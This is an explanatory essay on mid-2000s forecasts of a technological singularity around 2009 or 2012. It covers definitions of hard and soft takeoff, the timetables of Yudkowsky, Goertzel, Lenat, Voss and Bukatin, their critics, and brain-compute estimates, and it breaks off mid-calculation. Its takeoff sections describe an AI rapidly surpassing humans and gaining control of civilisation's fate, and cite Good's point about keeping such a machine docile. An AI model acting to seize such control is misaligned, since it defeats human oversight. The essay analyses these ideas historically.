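# Mid-2000s Predictions of a Singularity around 2009 or 2012, and the Case for a Hard Takeoff

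## What people meant by the singularity and by a hard takeoff

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point at which machines, or people augmented with machines, become more intelligent than any human being, and the future stops resembling the past. Between about 2005 and 2008, a small number of AI developers, futurists and mailing-list writers thought this could happen within a few years, and named years such as 2009, 2010 and 2012. Some of them also expected a "hard takeoff", in which an AI that had just reached human-level intelligence would far surpass it within days or months.

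The idea of a singularity is decades older than the predictions for 2009 and 2012. In a 1958 tribute to John von Neumann, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about technology progressing ever faster towards "some essential singularity" in human history. Artificial intelligence became part of the idea in 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good reasoned that a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design an even better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

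Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build this machine in the twentieth century. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave the event its present name and a later date. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, argued that the creation of greater-than-human intelligence was less than thirty years off and would end the human era. He knew how this sounded. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge pinned himself down: he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He relied mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and AI was only one of his four routes. (The others were computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain.)

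Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, still held to that window seventeen years later. The years 2009 and 2012 fall inside it, so anyone who favoured them could cite him as partial support. But the window spans twenty-five years, and Vinge gave no reason to prefer its first third.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

By 2010 the word had so many senses that some critics wanted to drop it. Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010), listed nine, and picked out three major groupings:

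- **Accelerating change.** Better technology helps people make better technology, so progress speeds up and carries the economy and society with it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate.
- **A prediction horizon.** Past some point, nobody can foresee events from what people know now, either because change is too quick or because minds cleverer than ours are in charge of it. This is Vinge's sense.
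- **An intelligence explosion.** Smarter systems make themselves smarter again, in a strong feedback loop that ends in superintelligence (an intellect far better than the best humans in practically every field). This is Good's.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of the Singularity Institute, had made the same division earlier. Yudkowsky (2007) added that each school has a modest claim and a strong one, and that the modest claims support each other while the strong ones tend to conflict. The strong claim about accelerating change is that technology follows smooth curves, so the arrival of AI can be forecast with fair precision. The strong claim about the horizon is that the world after superhuman intelligence is absolutely unpredictable. The strong claim about the intelligence explosion is that each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, like fissions in a chain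 reaction, and not necessarily along a smooth curve. Extending the current version of Moore's law (the regular doubling of what fits on a chip) past the first smarter-than-human AI to 2099 therefore contradicts both of the other schools.

Of these strong claims, only the one that technology follows a smooth curve yields a date, because you can read a year off the curve. The intelligence explosion thesis is about what happens once a machine can improve itself, and it is equally compatible with somebody building that machine in 2009 or in 2109.

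The choice of meaning also changes what a date refers to. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, a report for the magazine *Reason*, writes that Kurzweil expected AIs before 2030 and the singularity before 2050. Suppose he is right and a machine slightly cleverer than any person is running by, say, 2032. The Singularity Institute defined the singularity as "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence", so by its definition the singularity happens in 2032. By Kurzweil's, it could still be more than a decade away, even if the two sides agree about every event. Likewise, "singularity in 2012", with no definition, in a text from 2007 might mean the first machine at human level, the first one above it, or the transformation of everything else.

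Nothing has to become infinite in any of this, although the name suggests it. The mathematics behind the suggestion is short. Sandberg discusses a model in which knowledge *X* grows at the rate

*X*′ = *gX*^φ

where *g* sets the pace and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge speeds up the making of more. At φ = 1 growth is exponential: every doubling takes the same time, and no year is special. Above 1, each doubling comes quicker than the last. With φ = 2, for instance, every doubling takes half as long as the one before it, so an endless number of them fits into a finite stretch of time and the curve goes vertical on a definite date. Sandberg takes such a date as a possible sign of an abrupt change of regime, past which the model no longer applies, and he finds few people, if any, who believe in literally infinite progress. For the forecasts of the 2000s the φ = 1 case matters more.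 An exponential trend has no singularity in it. To get a year out of one, the forecaster has to bring in a threshold from elsewhere, such as the computing power of a human brain.

### Hard and soft takeoff

"Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence. Different authors give different lengths for it.

In a talk to the Accelerating Change conference, Vinge (2005) described a soft takeoff as one that takes years, perhaps with people still arguing about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff would be over in "perhaps less than 100 hours" and would come without obvious precursors. He could be hopeful about a soft takeoff, and listed books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec as examples. He compared a hard takeoff to an avalanche or an earthquake and thought it was quite possibly beyond any rational planning. His example was a work of science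 fiction, Greg Bear's "Blood Music".

LessWrong Wiki's *AI takeoff* gives a much wider range, with a hard takeoff lasting minutes, days or months and a soft one lasting years or decades. ("FOOM", a common nickname for a hard takeoff, comes from the same circle of writers.) A hundred hours (about four days) and six months both count as hard by this definition, though six months is more than forty times as long and is enough for a parliament to pass a law or a rival laboratory to catch up. So two people who both believe in a hard takeoff may expect quite different things to be possible during it.

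Whether a takeoff counts as hard also depends on when it is considered complete. Alignment Forum's *AI Takeoff* defines the end point as a system that is both superintelligent and able to control the fate of civilisation. A program could conceivably surpass the best human minds in a week and then need years to acquire factories, money or allies. This would be a hard takeoff if measured by intelligence alone, but a soft one under that definition.

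A takeoff may also be local or global. In Sandberg's terms, the growth can occur in one entity or small group, or in the economy as a whole. The LessWrong wiki defines a hard takeoff as local, with one system pulling away from everybody else. Under that definition, a worldwide boom in which thousands of firms improve their machines together is not a hard takeoff, even if it is quick.

### When it arrives, and how fast it goes afterwards

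People of the time often ran two questions together. When will human-level AI exist? And once it exists, how long until superintelligence? An answer to the "when" question is what researchers now call an AI timeline, which AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* defines as an expectation about how much time will pass before important AI events, especially human-level AI. A view about takeoff is an answer to the other one. Crossing them gives four positions, here with invented dates to make them concrete:

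| | Hard takeoff | Soft takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Early arrival** | Human-level AI in 2010, superintelligence the same year | Human-level AI in 2010, superintelligence in the 2020s |
| **Late arrival** | Human-level AI in 2030, superintelligence the same year | Human-level AI in 2030, superintelligence in the 2040s |

Kurzweil belongs at the bottom right. Vinge is nearest to the bottom left, though he held that view loosely. In a 2008 essay for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, he imagined a research group trying variants of its theory until one experiment "finally gets things right" and transforms the world in a matter of hours. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* said he thought this would "probably" happen, but in the words it quoted, he wrote of the "possibility" of a hard takeoff. In an interview that year, according to Orban's *Remembering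 Vernor Vinge*, he accepted that a takeoff of a hundred hours was a minority view among his peers and argued only that it was not entirely implausible.

The AI developer Ben Goertzel belongs in the top row, at least conditionally. In 2006 he gave a talk titled "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". The New Atlantis (2009), reporting from a conference where he spoke three years later, said his forecast was down to seven years, with the caveat that it had always been ten years *if we really tried*. The title alone doesn't settle which column he belongs in, because ten years to a singularity could mean nine years of work and one of takeoff, or human-level AI very soon and then years of gradual progress.

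The two questions are easy to confuse because in a hard takeoff, human-level AI and superintelligence arrive at almost the same time, so one date covers both. In a soft takeoff, they arrive years or decades apart, so a complete forecast needs a date for each.

Predictions about when human-level AI will arrive and how fast a takeoff will be also need different evidence. A chart of computing power can help estimate when human-level AI might arrive, but even a sound argument about self-improving programs concerns only what happens after that. Similarly, if 2012 passes and nobody has built a human-level machine, the early dates were wrong, but we still won't know how long a takeoff lasts, because none will have happened.

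The questions of when the singularity would arrive and how fast takeoff would be are somewhat related, though. Vinge guessed in 1993 that the software would be tricky, with many false starts, and that self-aware machines would probably not arrive until hardware was substantially more powerful than a human brain. If he was right, the first such machine would have computing power to spare, so a late arrival would make a fast takeoff somewhat more likely.

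### Who was making the forecasts

Few people were involved, and most of them knew each other. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was at the centre of this group. Its newsletter, *The SIAI Voice* (2004), carried the motto "A nonprofit and community for humane AI research". The institute's chief aim was for any smarter-than-human AI to be friendly to people.

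Goertzel was the founder and chief executive of Novamente, which sold software agents for virtual worlds. The company was also trying to build a general AI, which Goertzel hoped to develop from such agents. According to the company profile in Conscious Robots' *Ben Goertzel* (2008), Novamente dated from 2001, had more than twenty staff and had worked for clients such as Northrop Grumman and the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health. UMBC ebiquity's *Ben Goertzel* records that he was also director of research at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worried about superintelligence.

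Much of the debate took place on email lists. The Extropians list was a general forum for people with high hopes for technology, where Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated Vinge's singularity for two weeks, with Vinge taking part. SL4 was a narrower list, named after "Shock Level 4" on Yudkowsky's scale, which ranked future technologies by how much they alarm people. Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels* presented the scale as a test of what a reader could face with "calm acceptance". Yudkowsky warned newcomers to an online SL4 chat that the group would rather discuss advanced topics than go over the basics again. Such lists show what some enthusiasts believed, but they are poor evidence of how many other people agreed.

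The Singularity Summits, public conferences held yearly from 2006, are a better guide to that. Bailey and about 600 others attended the one that the Singularity Institute convened in San Francisco in September 2007. He opened his report by asking what a super-smart AI would do with people "by 2030, or by 2050 at the latest", which was his summary of the mood, not a poll of attendees. Kurzweil, speaking by video link, expected AIs before 2030. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, doubted that progress was accelerating across the board, and pointed out that world economic output had grown at a fairly steady 1.6 per cent a year over the past century.

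Peter Voss, a speaker and the founder of Adaptive A.I., went much further, saying that AIs would almost certainly arrive in under ten years and "quite likely in less than five years", or by September 2012. Bailey called him "even more bullish" than Kurzweil. People who attend a weekend conference on the singularity are presumably more willing than most to believe that it is near, so if 2012 stood out as a bold date even there, it was surely a minority prediction everywhere else.

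## Timetables from people who were trying to build AI

Voss and most of the others who named a year before 2015 were trying to build a general AI themselves. Their dates were largely estimates of how long their own work would take. This reasoning is easier to inspect than a general sense that technology is speeding up, because a builder has to name the steps. Several of them were also looking for money, which gave them a motive for optimism.

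A date given by someone trying to build AI can be a target, which is the date the project aims for, or a forecast, which is the date that person thinks most likely. For example, a student might set a target of June for handing in a thesis but admit, if pressed, that October is more likely. The two are easy to confuse when someone copies only the year.

### A deadline set by nanotechnology

Yudkowsky (1999) wrote the earliest detailed plan, *The Plan to Singularity*, when he was about twenty. It described how to get from the technology of the day to the first smarter-than-human intelligence by building a seed AI, a program that starts out less intelligent than a person and redesigns itself until it is more intelligent. He wrote that the project should aim for 2010, and that 2005 would be better, but "this is not the most likely date". He called the document an "interventionist timeline", meaning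 that it described how to change the future and did not claim to predict it.

He chose 2010 by comparing AI with other technologies in an appendix, not by estimating how quickly anyone could write an AI. For each technology he estimated a "CRNS" date, short for "Current Rate No Singularity", which is the year it would arrive if the world carried on at its present pace, with no special push and no help from the other technologies on his list. He put nanotechnology at 2010 or earlier, AI at 2020, and uploading (moving a human mind into a computer) at 2040.

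Yudkowsky used "nanotechnology" to mean machines that assemble things atom by atom, an idea he took from the engineer Eric Drexler. He expected the first such machines to lead quickly to nuclear war or something worse, which might kill everybody. A superintelligence could perhaps prevent this, but only if it existed first, and he estimated it would arrive ten years too late. He therefore thought somebody had to bring AI forward by a decade or more, which he considered feasible because money and effort could speed up AI fairly easily. He ruled out uploading because it was thirty years behind nanotechnology and much harder to speed up.

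His starting numbers were weakly supported. For nanotechnology he began with a date of 2015, which *Wired* magazine had attributed to Drexler in 1995. He adjusted it to a midpoint of 2012, with a 95 per cent chance of arrival between 2002 and 2020, then moved the midpoint to 2010 or earlier after reports of breakthroughs and large investments. He called his other figures "best guesses" and did not explain them. His estimate for AI was at least consistent with a calculation he made in 1996 from hardware trends, which pointed to a singularity in 2021 and appears in AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*. He expected AI in about 2020 without an effort to speed it up, but wanted it by 2010 because he thought he needed it by then.

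This argument supports hurrying, but it gives no reason to expect success. A town that expects a flood in ten years has good reason to finish its dam in nine, but the deadline doesn't shorten the time the concrete needs to set.

Mike Treder shared the worry about nanotechnology. In 2005 he wrote on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) that he felt "safe in stating" that general-purpose molecular manufacturing, another name for Drexler's atom-by-atom assembly, was likely within ten years. He feared "nano-anarchy" or "nano-tyranny" if it came before the world was ready. He was much more careful about AI, saying that he was no expert and could not tell how soon a machine would match human thought, if one ever did, or which of the two technologies would come first. Anyone who combined his date with Yudkowsky's reasoning would have concluded that an AI had to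 be finished by about 2015. But Treder's agreement adds little independent support, because both men relied on Drexler's concept and neither could point to a working assembler.

### From an industry to a small team

To meet the deadline, Yudkowsky planned to write a new programming language, Flare, and then an AI architecture called Aicore, which volunteers around the world would help develop as free software. Aicore would start as an intelligent debugger that made software cheaper to write. It was not meant to replace human experts, because too many AI companies had already promised that and failed. Companies would adopt Aicore to save money, and the industry that grew up around it would pay for most of the improvements. In the last stage, the Singularity Institute would run the finished seed AI on rented supercomputers.

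He thought an industry was necessary because a true mind was too complex for any single project "with a realistic level of funding". He estimated that about $100,000 would start the project and $300,000 would sustain it for at least three years, with one developer working on Flare and himself on Aicore. He did not believe that two programmers could bring about a singularity. He thought even a couple of dozen staff might not manage it by 2010, though they probably would given unlimited time.

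Within about a year, he reduced his estimate of the workforce needed from an industry to a team. After the Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000, he added a note to the plan calling much of it obsolete. He wrote that an AI industry might be unnecessary, that the institute no longer intended to work in the open, and that a private research team would build the seed AI in three stages. He attributed the change largely to a better understanding of seed AI, which now seemed to need fewer resources, and did not cite a working program. He kept the industry plan in reserve in case the problem turned out to be harder than expected.

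The 2010 date also changed from a deadline to a forecast. Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) quotes a guess from 2001 that the team's final-stage AI would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". The original statement added that this was only a guess and depended heavily on funding. The plan had treated 2010 as a deadline and explicitly not as the most likely year, and had given 2020 as the year AI would arrive unaided. The 2001 guess put the most likely year close to 2010, with 2020 as the end of the range.

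The two dates can be reconciled if the institute's work could save ten years, since the 2020 figure assumed no special effort and the institute was by then making one. The support for that saving was Yudkowsky's confidence in his own design. The deadline he needed to meet may also have influenced his estimate.

His other remarks from around this time don't settle the matter. He once said he did not "project" a date for the singularity and only had a target. He wanted it to happen in 2005, and thought he would have a reasonable chance if somebody gave him a hundred million dollars a year, a thousand times the yearly cost of the small project in his plan. He later explained that his real guess had been about 2008 to 2015, and that he had widened it to 2005 to 2020 so that anything outside the range seemed unlikely.

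Yudkowsky eventually disowned all of this, telling readers of his personal website to regard anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person who also happens to be named 'Eliezer Yudkowsky'". That includes the target, the nanotechnology deadline and the 2001 guess, so it would be a mistake to cite them as his settled opinion in later years.

Garfinkel concedes that it might be unfair to bring up what Yudkowsky wrote at about twenty, and admits he deliberately picked unflattering examples. But he doesn't think twenty is all that young, and he still counts the dates against Yudkowsky as a forecaster. According to Garfinkel, when Yudkowsky has written about his early mistakes, he has mostly discussed his failure to see how hard it would be to make an AI safe, and has said little about why the dates were wrong. Garfinkel also quotes an essay, which he dates to 2005 at the latest,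 in which Yudkowsky recruited for a very small team of brilliant programmers and said that his latest theory might let the project get by with fewer people. If that date is right, Yudkowsky may well have still believed in a small team after the years he disowned.

### Novamente's schedule

Goertzel's company had a schedule with more steps in it. SFAM (2006), in *AI Coming to a Computer Near You in 2014!*, a post on a cyberpunk blog, reproduced a summary of Novamente's project plan that had already passed through two other websites. According to the summary, the company was aiming for:

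- an "infant" acting on its own in a simulated world, in 2006 or 2007
- the equivalent of a young child, by 2009 at the latest
- possibly a "strongly self-modifying AI", as early as 2010
- human-level AI within six years (by 2012), with proper funding
- an AI able to reason abstractly and communicate in complex English, by 2014 "at the far end of the spectrum"

A machine that can't yet reason abstractly is hardly at human level, so 2012 and 2014 are probably early and late estimates for the same achievement.

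The order of the steps matters because strong self-modification could come two years before human-level AI, and the summary's writer thought it might start a rush into the singularity. Whether a machine with the mind of a child could usefully rewrite itself is a question for the theory of seed AI. If it could, a singularity would be possible under the schedule from 2010 onwards, but not certain. The blogger who passed on the schedule liked the project but was doubtful about how its success would be judged. People define a singularity differently, and if Novamente ever announced success, others might well disagree.

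In a talk that a Terasem journal printed in early 2007, Goertzel (2007) distinguished two ways of getting to artificial general intelligence. He expected that finding out how the brain works and imitating it would take until about 2040. Taking ideas from cognitive science and building something with ordinary computer science might work by 2020 if people made a concerted effort to fund it. His own system could get there "five years from now", provided that Novamente "got enough funding and everything went right". He mentioned a workshop "this past May", so he was probably speaking in the second half of 2006, and the five years would have ended in 2011, or in early 2012 counting from publication.

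He saw the computer-science route as a gamble because "maybe the designs we think of will fail". A faithful enough copy of a brain is almost bound to work eventually, but unlike a new design, it has to wait for the neuroscientists. He was open about having little basis for his numbers. He said he was taking 2020 "not quite out of a hat", had no time to give his reasons, and liked how it sounded. He also said that it is much easier to predict what will happen than when, and that even Microsoft couldn't tell how long its next version of Windows would take.

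He did give some facts that listeners could use to check the five-year figure. Novamente had been a spare-time project since 2001, and about 40 per cent of the system was in place. Three people had started working on it full time that year. At the pace of the first five years, the other 60 per cent would have taken another seven and a half, so five years was plausible for the programming if the team grew. But somebody would also have to teach the finished system. The AI controlled a figure in a video-game world that walked awkwardly and was learning to play fetch. Its teachers were testing whether it remembered that a hidden object still existed, which human babies learn in their first year or so, and had done little work on language. Nobody had taken a machine from playing fetch to adult conversation before, so he had no earlier example from which to estimate how long the teaching would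 take.

Goertzel's ten-year talk, also from 2006, points to 2016 "if we really, really try." Together, the two claims imply that a thinking machine could exist by 2011 or 2012 and that the singularity would follow about four or five years later, which would be a soft takeoff. (He may just have been more cautious in one talk than in the other.) The seven years he gave in 2009 also end in 2016. That's odd, because if the ten years start only when the effort is funded, and nobody had yet funded it, there should still have been ten years to go.

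### Three dates from outside the two projects

IEET's page also includes a bolder prediction than Treder's, from Doug Lenat, the head of the AI company Cycorp. Lenat had just told *New Scientist* that the world was heading for a singularity and "we will see it in less than 10 years", meaning before 2015. He based this on Cyc, a system that his staff had been filling with common-sense knowledge and that held about three million statements. He wanted to give Cyc just enough knowledge to start collecting more by itself, and he thought it was getting close to that point. He planned to open it to the public on the web that year.

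Lenat had more of a record than the other builders because he had also written Eurisko, an older program that invented its own rules of thumb. Yudkowsky, in his plan, called it the best existing example of a seed AI. Lenat also attached no condition to his date, at least in the words that Treder quoted, which left him less room to explain a miss. But in those remarks he does not explain how to get from a program that asks people sensible questions to one that ends the human era.

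Around 2006, somebody posted an unsigned "Singularity Timetable" on a Wikipedia talk page, where editors discuss an article. It listed human-level AI for 2009, and superintelligence and the singularity for 2012. Anyone can write on a talk page, so the post is evidence that these dates were in circulation and not much more. On its face, the three-year gap between human-level AI and superintelligence would be a soft takeoff under the usual definitions, not a hard one.

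Mishka Bukatin made the oldest of these estimates. In *Futurist Thought and Singularity*, a page on Brandeis University's computer science department website, he recalled a "gut-feeling estimate" from about 1998 that technology would probably reach the level required for a singularity between late 2010 and late 2014. He had noticed that people tend to push their predictions back as the years pass, so on 25 December 2010, as that period was beginning, he decided to keep his original estimate and wrote down why.

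His reasons were about programmers' tools. Over the previous decade it had become much easier to try out ideas quickly and to combine parts written in different programming languages. Python had spread, R had opened machine learning to people beyond a few specialists, and mathematical software was improving. He thought that developers who combined these trends should get programs that could write programs. He also thought computers were already powerful enough to run a general AI, if an ordinary digital computer could run one at all. This is a decent case that small teams could do more in 2010 than in 2000, but it doesn't show how much they would need to do, so we can't tell how close the tools were to being good enough.

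Bukatin updated the page in May 2020 to say that the singularity had obviously not happened. He noted that the deep learning revolution had happened within his predicted window, and dated it, with some reluctance to pick a single moment, to the AlexNet paper of December 2012. He wrote that program synthesis (software that writes software) and metalearning (systems that learn how to learn) had fallen short, and that there were still no artificial software engineers or researchers. In December 2022 he added that GPT-3 had brought reasonably good program synthesis soon after his previous note, and that "we might be really, really close now".

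Bukatin was unusually and usefully open, fixing the window in advance and judging the result himself. But he was estimating when the technology needed for a singularity would exist, which is harder to prove wrong than a date for the singularity itself. Someone could always claim that all the parts were available in 2014 and nobody had put them together. Bukatin instead named what had been missing in 2014, though in 2020 he wondered whether people now just needed to combine existing pieces.

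### What was supposed to happen in each year

The table compares the dates, with Voss's from the 2007 Singularity Summit. The years are when each person made or published their estimate.

| Who and when | Milestone | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bukatin, about 1998 | Technology needed for a singularity | Late 2010 to late 2014 | That ordinary digital computers can run a general AI |
| Yudkowsky, 1999–2000 | Smarter-than-human AI (target) | 2010, preferably 2005 | An AI industry, and funding for the institute |
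| Yudkowsky, 1999–2000 | AI without a special push | 2020 | Progress at the current rate, and no nanotechnology first |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | AI beyond human level | 2005 to 2020, probably 2008 or 2010 | Funding |
| Lenat, 2005 | Singularity | Before 2015 | None quoted |
| Novamente, 2006 | Equivalent of a young child | 2009 at the latest | Funding |
| Novamente, 2006 | Strongly self-modifying AI | Possibly from 2010 | Funding |
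| Novamente, 2006 | Human-level AI | 2012, or 2014 at the far end | Funding |
| Unsigned timetable, about 2006 | Human-level AI, then superintelligence and singularity | 2009, then 2012 | – |
| Goertzel, 2006 | Positive singularity | 2016 | "If we really, really try" |
| Goertzel, 2006–07 | General AI from Novamente | 2011 or 2012 | Enough funding, and everything going right |
| Goertzel, 2006–07 | General AI by computer science | 2020 | A concerted funding effort |
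| Voss, 2007 | AI | "Quite likely" by September 2012 | None reported |

None of these people put the singularity specifically in 2009. The unsigned timetable puts human-level AI in that year, and Novamente's plan calls for a machine equivalent to a young child. The nearest thing to a singularity in 2009 is Yudkowsky's 2001 guess of "2008 or 2010" for an event that counts as a singularity by the Singularity Institute's definition. The 2012 date has slightly more support. The unsigned timetable puts the singularity in that year, and both Novamente and Voss projected human-level AI, or something like it, by then.

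### What the builders took for granted

Several of the plans differ in design but share a few beliefs, one of which is that existing computers were good enough. Goertzel claimed in an October 2010 blog post, *what would it take to move rapidly*, to have a recipe for a human-level thinking machine that would run on the computers of the day. Bukatin agreed that existing computers were enough, but gave no figure for how much computing a mind needs. Yudkowsky was less sure. He listed access to hardware among the problems his project had to solve, and expected to need a supercomputer for the last step.

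Yudkowsky and Goertzel also thought the design was essentially known. Yudkowsky wrote that building a mind would take more genius than any breakthrough in history, but that his plan did not rely on further genius because the ideas he already had were enough. He expected to look back on this in five years and laugh. Goertzel believed in his own design just as sincerely, but allowed that he might be wrong or deluding himself.

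Yudkowsky and Goertzel both knew that AI researchers had been making and breaking promises since the 1950s, but they thought those researchers had hardly ever tried to build a whole mind. Yudkowsky counted only Eurisko as an attempt, and since it "did pretty well", he thought there was "no long history of failure to contend with". Goertzel complained of "distressingly little research" on general intelligence. At an AI conference with 2,000 people, perhaps 50 wanted to discuss it. He expected a revival within five to fifteen years and thought one exciting announcement would be enough to start it.

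If almost nobody had tried to build general intelligence, decades of disappointment are weak evidence of how a serious attempt would go, and a newcomer with a good idea might make rapid progress. But if people had stayed away because they could see no way to begin, the lack of attempts is itself evidence that the problem was difficult. Goertzel's own explanation is closer to the second. "It's just hard," he said, and researchers avoided it because it was harder than building narrow, single-purpose AI.

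The beliefs that a small team could do the job and that only money was missing follow from the belief about the design. If you know what to build, you can work out how many programmers you need and what they will cost, but otherwise you are paying for a search of unknown length and can't honestly say when it will end. All the funding estimates are therefore only as reliable as the designs, and the main evidence for the designs was their designers' judgement of them.

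### The critics of 2007, and Goertzel's reply

Some people said as much at the time. Dale Carrico, a critic of futurists with a doctorate in rhetoric, posted *The Superlative Summary* on his blog in October 2007, and a long argument followed in the comments. An anonymous commenter, whom the others called "Utilitarian", tried to list Carrico's views and say which were right. One view, which the commenter thought correct, was that Goertzel and Voss often made extreme claims about what was practical in the near term and had been "visibly miscalibrated for years". (People are miscalibrated when their confidence doesn't match how often they are right.)

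When another commenter quoted Goertzel's estimate that $5 million would be enough "to create Singularity" from the existing Novamente design, Utilitarian called such statements ridiculous and attributed them to "self-deception, salesmanship, or both". Webmind, Goertzel's previous AI project, had failed, Utilitarian argued, and very talented computer scientists had failed repeatedly before him. Utilitarian also thought no project could succeed without extraordinary people. But the commenter agreed with the AI builders about nearly everything else, considering superintelligent AI feasible, taking its dangers seriously and defending the abilities of Kurzweil and Yudkowsky.

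Utilitarian did not list any failed forecasts, though, and in October 2007 most of the years in the table were still to come. So the charge rested more on the failure of earlier projects than on missed dates. Those failures were a reasonable ground for doubt, but they could not show that the next design would fail too.

Carrico had a more basic objection, and refused to discuss how long superintelligence would take until the people predicting it knew what "intelligent" meant. This is a problem for a schedule with a stage called "the equivalent of a young child", though it is too strong as a general rule, because people made useful forecasts about flight before they had a good theory of it. It is much harder to test whether a program understands the world as well as a four-year-old than whether it plays fetch, and a company with investors to please would be judging its own results. Goertzel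 partly agreed, because he disliked the phrase "human level AI" and thought it poorly defined for a mind very unlike ours.

Goertzel later answered doubts about his dates in a separate online discussion. As far as he could remember, every projection he had made about his own work had assumed adequate funding. Webmind had been well funded for a short time, but Novamente and its open-source successor, OpenCog Prime, never had been. He now thought OpenCog Prime could reasonably lead to human-level AI in three to ten years. He considered $10 million a year for a decade ample, and thought that with care and luck $1.5 million a year might bring amazing results within three years. He had no mathematical proof that the design would work and no rigorous calculation to support the timing.

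He added that he would consider the work about equally worthwhile if his estimate of three to ten years were five times too short, meaning fifteen to fifty years, and that only a factor of ten would make him hesitate. This is a sensible attitude for somebody deciding what to work on. It also means that the date had very little influence on his own thinking, and other people should probably not have relied on it more than he did.

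### When nobody meets the condition

Goertzel's defence is logically sound. "If we get the money, we will have human-level AI in five years" is not false just because five years pass without the money, but it isn't confirmed either. In that case, we learn only that Goertzel was confident.

It is a mistake to read a date that depends on funding as an unconditional prediction. In an invented example, a project has a 10 per cent chance of finding the money, a 30 per cent chance of succeeding within five years if it does, and almost no chance if it doesn't. Its overall chance of success within five years is then about 3 per cent. The founder could say "five years, with funding" in good faith and still think the machine very unlikely to exist in five years. A reader who remembers only "five years" will think the founder was far more confident than that.

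A prediction that depends on "everything went right" is harder to test than one that depends on "enough funding". Anyone can check whether a company has received $5 million. But if "everything" includes the design turning out to be correct, the prediction is nearly a tautology, and no outcome could count against it. Trying "really, really" hard has the same problem, because after any failure somebody can say that people should have tried harder.

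Still, an unfunded plan can provide some evidence. Its early stages usually cost less than its later ones, so a project on a small budget can complete some of them and test its estimates. Novamente's plan suited such a test because an infant was due in 2006 or 2007 and a child by 2009. When *what would it take to move rapidly* appeared in October 2010, Goertzel was still looking for the money to create what he called the virtual toddler. Lack of funds may explain the whole delay, but even so, the work had given people outside the project little reason to believe the later dates, which depended on how quickly a toddler would develop.

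The low price makes it harder to blame the project's lack of funds on cost. An investor who thought a human-level AI would be worth even a billion dollars should have been willing to pay $5 million for any chance better than one in 200. Goertzel evidently found nobody who had the money and believed the odds were that good. This is only weak evidence against the design, because few investors would have studied it, and Goertzel's customers needed only fairly simple pattern-mining and language software.

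## Dates drawn from trends in computing power

Goertzel and Bukatin thought computers were already fast enough, and based their predictions on how much software was left to write. Other forecasters estimated how much computing a human brain does, worked out when a machine could do as much, and added some time for the software. Anybody can repeat this calculation with other numbers, so it is easier to check than a programmer's confidence in his own design. But the answer can change by decades depending on the numbers used.

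### The speed of a brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec got his estimate from the eye. The retina and a robot vision program both have to pick out edges and movement in an image, and Moravec had been working on such programs since the early 1970s. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, put the retina's output at about a million detections, repeated ten times a second. A program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so a computer that matches a retina must carry out

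1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second.

The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of the brain does as much computing for its size as the retina does, the whole brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion) instructions per second.

Moravec thought chess supported this figure. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, its special chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, about a thirtieth of his estimate for a brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply about the same fraction of his brainpower to chess, which would explain why the two were nearly evenly matched. But he had no separate measurement of that fraction, so the agreement is weak evidence for his estimate.

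The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom instead counted signals between brain cells. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he assumed 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 connections each, about 100 signals per second along each connection, and 5 bits of information per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he rounded to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He thought the true figure could not be much higher and might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together for their signal to stand out from background noise. He used Moravec's figure as the lower end of his range and his own as the upper end.

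These two estimates differ by a factor of a thousand because they assume different ways of building the machine. Bostrom's figure allows for simulating every neuron. Moravec's leaves only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he admitted was probably too few to simulate one. His machine would need a much more efficient program that reproduces what a clump of a thousand neurons achieves together, and somebody would first have to find out what the clump does.

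Moravec had also changed his estimate more than once. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled that he began in the 1970s with 10¹², which he got by comparing switching in brains and in circuits. In the mid-1980s he used the retina and got 10¹³. He later raised this tenfold, to 10¹⁴, by scaling up from the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons, since neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be bigger.

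More detailed simulations need far more computing power. In 2005 a Swiss research institute and IBM started the Blue Brain project, which aimed to model a small column of brain tissue down to the electrical channels in its cells. Bostrom calculated in a postscript that simulating a whole brain at that level of detail would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. Hardly anyone thought a mind needed all of that detail, but nobody could say how much could safely be left out.

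### From a speed to a year

The next step is to extend Moore's law until computers reach the chosen speed. Bostrom applied the law to processor speed, which he took to double every 18 months, and noted that the latest figures suggested 12. The calculation is

year = starting year + doubling time × log₂(speed needed ÷ speed available)

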